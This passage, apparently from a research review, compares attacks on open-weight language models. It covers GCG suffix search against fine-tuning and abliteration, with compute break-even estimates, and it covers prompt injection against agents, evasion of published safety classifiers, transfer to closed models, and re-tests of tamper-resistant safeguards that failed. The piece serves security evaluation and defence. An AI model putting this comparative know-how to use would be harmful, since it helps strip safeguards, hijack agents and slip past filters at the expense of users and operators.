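The difference in computation between GCG and fine-tuning is far smaller than the difference in their reported pass counts, because the work per pass varies. GCG's count is between 160 and about 12,800 times that of fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning counts match the number of training steps, and each step processes a batch of 8 to 64 examples of up to 512 tokens each. Che and colleagues warn that the amount of text varied between attacks and that passes do not translate consistently into arithmetic operations.

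The fine-tuning counts also look incomplete. The paper's main text describes runs of at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but a table of training settings in the July 2025 version lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples.

A better comparison would count the operations. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a standard approximation in which a forward pass takes

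2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens. A backward pass takes about twice as many. Training on a token therefore takes about 6N operations, and reading one takes 2N.

For a model with 8 billion weights, 16 training steps on batches of eight 512-token examples process 65,536 tokens, which takes 6 × 8 billion × 65,536, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁵, operations. A 50-step run with the same batches takes 9.8 × 10¹⁵. If each of GCG's forward passes covers a single text of 100 tokens, a typical length for a request and suffix in Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the passes in the table take between 8.2 × 10¹⁵ and 4.1 × 10¹⁶ operations.

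On these assumptions, GCG took 3 to 13 times as much computation as the 16-step run, and 0.8 to 4 times as much as the 50-step run. The assumptions probably understate GCG's computation relative to fine-tuning's, since a universal search has to test suffixes on several questions and many training examples would be shorter than 512 tokens. Even so, fine-tuning's advantage in this experiment was probably closer to a factor of ten than to thousands. The advantage would have been larger if GCG had run for its usual 500 rounds.

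### When changing the model pays for itself

Fine-tuning and abliteration only have to be done once, while ordinary GCG has to be run again for every request. GCG might therefore be more efficient for an attacker with a single question, but changing the model is certainly more efficient for one with a thousand.

Let F be the cost of changing the model and c the cost of searching for one suffix. Suppose that the changed model answers a share q of requests and that the search succeeds on a share p. After n requests, each answer has cost F/(nq) with the changed model and c/p with GCG, leaving aside the small cost of writing the answers. The two are equal when

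n = (F/c) × (p/q).

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis spent about 64 GPU-hours on per-request GCG for 100 requests on each of three models, or roughly 13 minutes per search. For p and q, take the 44 and 92 per cent that Dubey and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B for I-GCG and for removing the refusal direction. Volkov fine-tuned the very similar Llama 3 8B in five minutes. With those numbers,

n = (5/13) × (44/92) ≈ 0.2,

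so changing the model is cheaper even for a single request.

The figures come from different papers and different GPUs, so the exact break-even point is unreliable, but the conclusion holds even if the figures are far off. If the attacker needs an hour of GPU time to change the model because the first few attempts fail, the break-even point rises to 2.2 requests, and changing the model takes less GPU time from the third request onward. If it takes five hours, the break-even point is about 11 requests.

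Computing costs so little here that the attacker's time probably matters more. Unlike fine-tuning and abliteration, GCG doesn't require the attacker to collect examples or requests, but the attacker still has to get specialised software working and tune it to the model. Only the difference in effort between the methods affects the break-even point, and there is little reason to think GCG takes less effort.

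The most favourable evidence for GCG comes from Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measured how many operations an attack needs before half of the requests succeed. On three safety-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GCG needed 400 to 521 trillion operations per request and at most ten rounds of search, hundreds of times fewer operations than a full search of 500 rounds. If GCG takes about 500 trillion operations per request and the fine-tuned model answers 90 per cent of requests, the 16-step fine-tuning run would take less computation in total than GCG from the fourth request onward.

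In the same experiments, changing the model did not always take less computation than prompting it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested ready-made jailbreak templates, such as an instruction to play a character who never refuses. On the same three models, these needed only 23 to 41 trillion operations per request to reach 50 per cent. Fine-tuning would take around 75 requests to break even with the template that needed the least computation, so an attacker with only a handful of questions might try templates first. This favours prompts in general but not gradient search, which needed 13 to 20 times as much computation as the templates.

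Gradient search also becomes less attractive as models grow. Between the Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed to reach 50 per cent rose 20-fold for GCG but less than tripled for the templates. The computation for a fine-tuning run of fixed length grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so it would rise about 14-fold between these two models. Three models from one family are not enough to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect GCG to compare better on the much larger open-weight models that people use now.

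### What universal prompts change

A universal suffix also has a one-off cost. If finding it costs U and it works on a fraction p of n requests, each answer costs U/(np). For the changed model, each answer costs F/(nq), where F is the cost of changing the model and q is the fraction of requests it answers. The number of requests cancels out when the two are compared, so the changed model no longer gains an advantage as the attacker makes more requests. The comparison depends on the setup costs and success rates of the two attacks.

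In the available measurements, changing the model took less set-up time than finding adversarial prompts. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis spent about 16 GPU-hours finding universal GCG suffixes for three models, or more than five GPU-hours per model. On two of the three, the suffixes barely improved on plain requests. Volkov's fine-tuning took minutes, and even the slower of Young's abliteration searches typically took well under two hours.

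In Arditi and colleagues' tests on Qwen 7B, a universal suffix had a success rate only six percentage points below that of editing the weights. An attacker who already had such a suffix would gain little by editing the model, apart from answers to the few requests on which the suffix fails.

Once someone publishes an adversarial suffix for a particular open-weight model, other attackers can use it with almost no effort by pasting a line of text into their prompts. Publishing a modified copy of the model similarly spares others the work of modifying it themselves. The full copy is a far larger download than a suffix, though a LoRA adapter is much smaller than a full copy. With a modified model, users don't need to add anything to each request.

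## Where white-box prompts may still be useful

White-box prompts may still be useful against a system that is neither built on a closed model nor the attacker's own copy, such as the bank's assistant, which runs on a public Qwen model. Two arguments rule out nearly every other use. An attacker who works on their own copy of a model has little reason to run GCG, because changing the model is usually cheaper and works better. For closed models, *Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge* (2025) points out that commercial services such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini don't reveal their gradients, and concludes that white-box attacks are "not applicable to real-world deployment scenarios".

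Attackers might also optimise a prompt on an open model and try it on a closed one, or use gradients to alter an image instead of text. But these uses matter to an attacker only if simpler methods, mainly handwritten prompts and automated searches that need no gradients, don't work just as well. Developers can run the same attacks to test their defences.

### Instructions planted for agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails, move money or delete files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, document or web page, and an agent that reads the text follows those instructions instead of its user's request. Like the bank's assistant, the agent runs on somebody else's system.

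Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, one language model writes and revises the planted text, a second scores how the agent responds, and the search continues from the best versions. TAP never sees the agent's weights. The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulation with office, banking, travel and chat tools, which checks whether the agent really performed the attacker's action. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model:

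| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a prompt made for one task (per cent) | 23.0 | 44.6 |
| Success with one universal prompt (per cent) | 24.1 | 45.2 |
| Hours per search, one task | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Hours per search, universal | 21.9 | 2.4 |

A plain, unoptimised instruction worked about 25 per cent of the time on chat tasks, 20 per cent on banking tasks and almost never on the rest. Its overall success rate was roughly 11 per cent. GCG about doubled that rate, and TAP about doubled GCG's.

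TAP's lead depends on which model writes the prompts. The table gives results with GPT-5. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate fell to 36.6 per cent for single tasks and 10.7 per cent for universal prompts, the latter less than half of GCG's universal rate. Models with safety training also sometimes refused to write an attack, and a few wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them. GCG avoids this problem because it doesn't need a model to write the attack text. However, an attacker could probably get round the refusals by using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Changing a private copy would then help with an attack on someone else's system, although Hofer and colleagues did not test this.

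They did test how much the gradients contribute to GCG by replacing its gradient-based choice of swaps with random swaps on the chat and office tasks, leaving everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33 per cent of the time and the gradient version about 25 per cent. Experiments on ordinary jailbreaks had similar results. Hayase and colleagues found that their version with random swaps outperformed the original GCG by about 30 per cent on Vicuna 7B. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) gave a basic random search the same amount of computing as GCG on Llama 2 7B. The random search succeeded on 42 per cent of requests and GCG on 45 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

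These random searches still need the model's token probabilities, which anyone running a copy can read. The published weights therefore help the attacker mainly by providing a copy to practise on, where failed attempts have few consequences and nobody else sees them. The gradients seem to add very little, at least as GCG uses them.

Newer methods may get more out of gradients. The best one in *Claudini* lets each position in the suffix hold a blend of many tokens, adjusts the blend with gradients, and gradually narrows it to a single token. It always succeeded against the Llama model trained to ignore planted instructions, but in that test the attacker only had to make the model print one particular word. Nasr and colleagues used a model-guided search without gradients to attack the same defence in AgentDojo, where the attacker has to make the agent carry out an action. They succeeded 96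 per cent of the time, whereas the defence's developers had reported 2 per cent for AgentDojo's standard attacks. So attackers don't seem to need gradients even against this defence.

An attacker also needs to know about the deployed model, since the bank, for example, may have fine-tuned its Qwen model on its own documents. *Snare* (2026) reports that adversarial suffixes optimised on a base model lose most of their effect on versions adapted with LoRA. Hofer and colleagues' results are more favourable to the attacker. They selected tasks where GCG had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried the same planted text on larger Qwen models. Universal prompts succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time on the original model, 36.0 per cent on one with 32 billion parameters and 29.6 per cent on one with 235 billion. An attacker may therefore need to know only the model's family. But Hofer and colleagues assume that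 the attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt format, which a company might keep secret.

It is unclear whether anyone has used optimised injections outside research. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that most prompt injections use handwritten instructions, which are often effective. Even in research, only six of the 37 works on injection attacks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) use gradients, and another eight use automated searches without them. These counts of papers don't show that criminals avoid gradients, but criminals have little reason to learn a more difficult technique as long as handwritten instructions work.

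### Published safety classifiers

The filters that hosting companies use are often language models, called classifiers, and some developers publish the weights so that other companies can run them. A customer of a hosted service can't switch such a classifier off, but can download it and practise on it until a harmful message passes. This is probably the clearest case in which reading the weights helps someone who can't change the deployed copy.

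The attack that *Claudini*'s agents developed against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b makes the classifier skip its reasoning and give a verdict of "safe". Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU, which a person renting one GPU could afford. But the same message must also get the model behind the classifier to answer, and the experiment measured only the classifier's verdict. A company can also run the classifier on the model's answers, which the attacker doesn't write.

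Simpler methods also work well here. Hayase and colleagues attacked Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta publishes, without using gradients or another model. After 320 queries per message, 87 per cent of their test messages passed with a 20-token suffix. The researchers then attacked OpenAI's live commercial moderation service, whose weights are secret. About 34 per cent of the messages passed without a suffix. A single universal suffix, which took 2,000 free requests to find, let 99.2 per cent of new messages through.

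Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers that detect prompt injections, three of which had published weights. Their model-guided search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four and 71 per cent against the fourth. The search received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. A company might hide this score from its customers, but anyone who runs a published classifier can see it. As with agents, an attacker can therefore benefit from a local copy without calculating gradients.

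The search also produced more natural text than GCG-style attacks, whose suffixes are mostly random-looking strings. One successful injection looked like an ordinary note about company policy, and a classifier that blocked such notes would also block many harmless messages. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that a filter measuring how predictable text is would catch their own GCG-style suffixes, though attackers could try to make them more fluent.

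### Prompts carried over to closed models

White-box attacks threaten closed models, whose weights outsiders can't read, if prompts found on an open model also work on them. Hayase and colleagues report that the suffixes Zou and colleagues made on Vicuna models in 2023 worked on 66 per cent of requests to Google's Bard and 46 per cent to GPT-4, but only 2 per cent to Claude.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested how reliable this transfer is. They made new suffixes with the combinations of models that Zou and colleagues had found most effective, then tried them on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. The average rise was close to zero for the six models whose developers had trained refusals through preference optimisation, which contrasts safe answers with harmful ones.

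Suffixes made on safety-trained models transferred no better to other models. Those made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that their results differ from Zou and colleagues' mainly because they tested a wider range of models.

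Part of the failure comes from GCG itself. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, suffixes optimised on that model raised harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. A suffix that barely works on the model it was optimised for is unlikely to work on another. Too little computing probably doesn't explain the result, because Meade and colleagues gave each search up to 24 hours, and the searches ran for about 1,730 rounds on average, compared with 500 in the original work. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

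Later results on closed models also vary widely:

| Closed model | Success of GCG prompts made on open models (per cent) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 66 | Zou and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 46 | Zou and colleagues |
| Claude (2023) | 2 | Zou and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| Gemini Pro | 12.5 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
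| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7 | Hofer and colleagues |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | Hofer and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Hofer and colleagues tried to hijack agents, which is harder than getting a chatbot to answer, and they optimised their prompts on just one small model. So the table can't show how much of the decline comes from better safety training, but it suggests that the high rates of 2023 are a poor guide to newer models.

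Improved versions of the attack have succeeded mostly on older models. *TAO-Attack* reports an 82 per cent success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix made on Vicuna, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SALSA* (2026), which appeared in November, trains a generator on suffixes that other researchers had optimised on three open models, but its closed targets are still GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Success on models this old is weak evidence of how the attacks would perform on the systems that companies sell today.

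### Why some suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes suffixes that transfer. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then measured how far each suffix moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction:

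push = r·x − r·x′,

where r is the refusal direction, x the activation vector for the request alone, and x′ the vector for the request with the suffix. If a request has a component of 5 along r and the suffix lowers it to 2, the push is 3.

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on requests and models they weren't optimised for. Requests that activated the refusal direction weakly to begin with were easier to attack. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered much less. Suffixes made on the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. This difference may help explain why Hofer and colleagues saw transfer between Qwen models while Meade and colleagues saw none between Llama models.

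To make GCG search for prompts that work on many models, an attacker has to run it on several at once, which is difficult because it uses gradients. Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so the gradient for one model's tokens can't be used to rank token swaps for another. Nurlanov and colleagues avoided this problem by making random changes and scoring the resulting text separately on each model. Their prompts worked on 82.9 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0 per cent to GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2 per cent to Gemini Pro. They allowed up to 20 prompts per request, which probably explains some of their lead over GCG, but the comparison provides no evidence that gradients help prompts transfer between models.

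*Guiding not Forcing* (2025) similarly argues that some handwritten prompts transfer well, but that gradient search finds few of them because it explores only part of the space of possible prompts.

An attacker who can send messages to a closed model may not need to transfer prompts from an open one. Against GPT-5, TAP's universal prompts succeeded in only 4.7 per cent of attempts, but when Hofer and colleagues repeated the search four times, TAP worked at least once on 30 per cent of the tasks. GCG prompts made on open models succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts.

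Direct attacks have limits too, because companies control what their services reveal. Hayase and colleagues forced a version of GPT-3.5 to output exact harmful sentences, succeeding on 86 per cent of them for no more than 20 cents each. Their method relied on token probabilities that OpenAI's service disclosed. OpenAI changed the service in March 2024, which made the attack much more expensive. Practising on a similar open model becomes more useful to attackers as companies hide more. But prompts written by people also have trouble transferring from open models to closed ones. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

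### Images and sound

Carlini and colleagues' attacks on chatbots that accept images showed that gradients are more useful for images than for text. An altered image can look normal to a person, unlike a string of random tokens. Sound recordings, like images, consist of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly, so the same method should in principle work on models that accept speech.

White-box attacks add little for an attacker with a private copy of the model, but they could matter against an agent that processes web pages, photographs or scanned documents on somebody else's system. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes white-box attacks that redirect a model or agent towards the attacker's goals through its visual input. It also reports that researchers commonly use white-box attacks to measure a system's worst-case vulnerability, which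 is not evidence that criminals use them.

The attack probably has to target a known open-weight model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tried to make images that would jailbreak many models at once, but the images rarely worked on models other than the ones used to make them. Transfer partly succeeded when two models had started from identical weights and one had received more training. It failed when developers had used a different training procedure to connect the image-processing part to the language model. An image made with public weights might therefore still work after a company has adapted the model a little, but probably not on an unrelated closed model.

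*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that do transfer between models, so the earlier failures may have been due to weak methods, as they were for text before GCG. But an agent that can process an image can usually also read text in it, and an attacker can write that text without gradients. Optimised images would have a clear advantage mainly where a person or a filter checks the image for suspicious text.

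### Testing and training defences

White-box prompts can be useful to developers even if no attacker ever uses them, because developers want to know whether any attack works. They can accept a test that is slow or takes a lot of compute, whereas an attacker wants the easiest method that works.

Two papers from October 2026 used white-box attacks to test defences against prompt injection. *Heads of Security* (2026) collected tasks on which a standard handwritten injection had failed against all three versions of its target model. It then ran one of the methods designed by *Claudini*'s agents on 100 of these tasks, allowing 10¹⁷ operations for each task and model. A test like this can find weaknesses that a fixed list of known prompts would miss. *SecPO* (2026) ran GCG against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, although its threat model assumes that attackers can't read the weights. GCG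 succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time against the model trained with *SecPO*'s method, compared with 8.7 per cent for an existing training method. A second white-box attack succeeded slightly more often against *SecPO*'s method, at 10.6 per cent compared with 9.7 per cent. A developer who ran only one of these two attacks could reach the wrong conclusion about which training method was safer.

*Claudini* argues that defences should at least withstand attacks that AI agents have tuned against them. This seems reasonable, since *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that most defences are still tested only against handwritten templates. But resisting gradient-based attacks such as GCG is weak evidence of safety. The developers of Data Sentinel, a detector of prompt injections, reported that it missed almost none of the GCG attacks they tried, but Nasr and colleagues later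 used reinforcement learning to bypass it in every case.

The same danger exists for open-weight models. Meade and colleagues' searches mostly failed on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so a developer relying on GCG might have judged that model fairly safe to publish. But Arditi and colleagues removed most of its refusals with one edit to the weights. Developers of open-weight models need to test tampering directly, and Che and colleagues found that such tests also help predict how well attacks on the input will work.

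Developers can also train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. Nasr and colleagues warn that a fixed collection of attacks isn't enough. They broke three defences trained in roughly this way, with success rates of 96 to 100 per cent. In image recognition, models became truly robust when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training. Doing this with GCG would be slow, but developers can train against small changes to the model's internal vectors instead. Rando and colleagues list this method among the existing defences, although they note that it offers no guarantee. So even developers, who have a good reason to use gradients, often have a more practical way to use them than searching for text.

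### The claim that survives

The argument against white-box prompts holds for an attacker who can change the model they want to use. White-box prompts may still be useful against an agent or classifier that somebody else runs, because an attacker can prepare them on a public copy. For text, though, current experiments suggest that searches without gradients usually work about as well or better. The case for gradients is stronger for images and for developers' own tests.

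## Safeguards built to survive modification

Changing a model is a better attack than searching for prompts mainly because trained refusals are easy to remove. If developers could make refusals survive fine-tuning and abliteration, attackers might have to go back to prompts. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences with this aim, but most have done badly when others tested them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, although it limits a model's knowledge rather than its compliance with harmful requests.

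A defence has to keep the model useful as well as safe. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be worthless. They also assume the attacker has a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. Someone with enough compute for a large part of the original training could build a model without safeguards from scratch.

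### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which rehearses the attack during training:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for several steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how harmful the attacked copy is.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text unchanged.
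5. Repeat from step 2 with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, training minimises

λ₁ · S(θ + Δ) + λ₂ · R(θ),

averaged over the simulated attacks. Here θ stands for the weights and Δ for the change that an attack makes to them. S is low when the attacked model is still safe, and R is low when the defended model still handles harmless text well. Δ depends on θ, because the attack starts from the current weights, but tracing that dependence through every step of the attack is impractical. TAR therefore treats Δ as a constant when it calculates the gradient.

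For S, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. The loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but soon fell again, so an attacker only had to keep training. They got better results by training the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens, which eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

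Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and b the gradient of the loss on harmless text. A fine-tuning step on the harmful examples moves the weights by −ηh, which changes the loss on harmless text by about

−η(b·h).

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of its loss on harmful and harmless text point in roughly opposite directions. Fine-tuning that lowers the loss on harmful text then raises the loss on harmless text, so an attacker who makes the model more compliant also makes it worse at harmless tasks.

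Kuo and colleagues extended simulating the attack during training to abliteration. Their abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) calculates a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most probable. It then adjusts the original weights so that those answers are less probable after the same edit. An older method, ReFAT, also simulates the removal of refusal directions during training.

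### Disrupting the representation of harmful text

Other defences try to stop the model from processing harmful text properly. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model so that its activations for harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breaking as a baseline for its own defence. Circuit breaking trains a model by comparing its new activations with the original ones. Suppose a harmful passage originally produced the activation vector (3, 1). Training pushes the new vector towards a right angle with the old one, for example to (−1, 3), since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Later layers that relied on the old direction then receive no signal along it. A second training term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were.

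### Claims of durability that did not hold up

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise and TAR on the defended models that the developers had published. Both defences failed, although the tests used only the kinds of attack that the developers had said the defences could resist.

RepNoise's developers reported that their model refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions even after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the examples in a fixed order, so the same attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

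Qi and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B from which TAR's developers had tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing. In the original tests, two of three fine-tuning attacks had recovered none of the knowledge, and the third had raised the score to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, all three raised the score above 60 per cent at least once, close to that of the model without TAR.

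The researchers also found out why some of the attacks had failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning the TAR model produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. TAR had made the start of fine-tuning unstable but had not removed the knowledge. When they increased the step size more gradually, the attack worked reliably.

Fine-tuning on unrelated material gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge had survived. Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on text that its developers had wanted it to remember. This text should have taught it nothing about biological weapons, yet the model regained most of its lost score. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. Che and colleagues' attacks on unlearning had a similar result.

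Averaging test results can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The original version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of them variations on fine-tuning with the same biology data. An attacker needs only one attack to work, and the developers' own results showed that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the defence. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of burglary tools for 15 minutes.

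### Tests on many models

Small changes in settings can decide whether an attack works, so Hossain and colleagues searched for effective settings instead of fixing them in advance. They tested nine tampering attacks on 21 models, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack. Even when attacks could lower the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth, every model exceeded 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. Fine-tuning with a jailbreak built into the training examples gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models.

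Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had defended with TAR, circuit breaking, ReFAT and two related methods. The undefended model reached a maximum of 0.88. TAR lowered that to 0.76, but even before any attack the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

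Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four made almost no difference on the two chat models. Another two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10 per cent without making them safe. A developer who used either of these two defences would lose the model's usefulness and gain very little safety.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2 per cent harmful. After some tuning, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it lowered the score of the base version of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples by mistake, but an attacker who wants to remove the safeguards would use more harmful data.

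Casper and colleagues describe a general gap between developers' results for their defences and those of independent testers. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences survive only several hundred steps in independent tests. The gap is smaller than it looks because each step processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap seem much bigger. The re-tests of RepNoise and TAR are better evidence of a gap, since they used the developers' own models and nearly the same attacks.

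### Attacks that require no training

TAR and SEAM assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues applied both defences to several small models in May 2026 and attacked them with abliteration and a fixed prefill instead. Across the models and sets of requests, they report that success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

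| Requests answered (per cent) | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. This is unsurprising because steps along the harmful gradient damage a model under SEAM, but abliteration takes no such steps. The abliterated model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 61.5 per cent on MMLU compared with 63.0 before the edit.

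Prefilling added little on this model. It helped more on the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, where abliteration alone succeeded on 41 per cent of BeaverTails requests and abliteration with prefilling succeeded on 80 per cent. A better prefill than the stock phrase tested might have a larger effect.

TAR looks stronger, but the TAR model had lost a lot of ability, scoring 47 per cent on MMLU compared with 68 for the original. It also answered 29 per cent of HarmBench requests without any attack, which doesn't fit the claim that success started below 10 per cent. The paper's figures for TAR also conflict, because in a separate analysis of how many edits an attacker needs, the full search succeeded on 77 per cent of HarmBench requests, not 33.

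These abliteration figures also count the best of up to 96 edits for each request, which matters most for TAR. After the single edit that did best on other requests, the TAR model answered only 6 per cent of BeaverTails requests, hardly more than with no attack. An attacker could keep several edited copies and ask all of them each question, but would have to work out which answers were good. The SEAM model answered 84 per cent of AdvBench requests after a single edit.

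Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART, lowered the success rate of abliteration on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model from 93 to 49 per cent, or to 67 per cent if the attacker also used a prefill. The model also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ART did nothing to stop fine-tuning, so the researchers combined it with TAR:

| Requests answered (per cent) | No defence | TAR | ART | TAR and ART |
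|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 77 | 50 | 77 | 43 |
| After abliteration | 99 | 83 | 65 | 67 |

The combination is the best defence they tried, but an attacker would still get answers to two-thirds of the requests. Abliteration succeeded 83 per cent of the time against TAR in this experiment, compared with 26 per cent in the earlier one, although both experiments used BeaverTails requests and the same original model. TAR's resistance to abliteration evidently depends a lot on the experimental setup.

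ART's failure against fine-tuning fits the results for ReFAT. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, preparing a model for the removal of its refusal direction did not protect it from other attacks. Their nine attacks did not include abliteration, the attack ReFAT was designed to resist. A developer who defends against one kind of tampering can't assume any protection against another, and the attacker can choose which kind to use.

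### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

All the defences so far start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, so the attacker only has to change how it responds. If a model never learned how to do something, the attacker has to teach it with training data that contains the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They used two filters:

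1. A keyword filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of specialised biological vocabulary. More than 90 per cent of documents pass without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

The whole filtering process took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the second filter and removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. Their scores on questions about biological threats fell sharply, and dropped to the level of chance when the test did not show them a list of possible answers.

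The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 scientific documents on the removed subjects. After 10,000 steps and roughly 300 million tokens, the filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models. RepNoise and TAR failed this same test, and passing it is good evidence that the knowledge was missing.

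The computing for this attack was still cheap. Each run took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would probably cost an attacker about a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

They think the training data may be the real obstacle. Building WMDP, which includes the documents used in this attack, cost more than $200,000, and those documents are fairly harmless stand-ins for the information an attacker would want. Collecting the dangerous material itself would require expertise that many attackers lack. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, and an attacker with the expertise to collect it might not need the model.

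Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences they tried.

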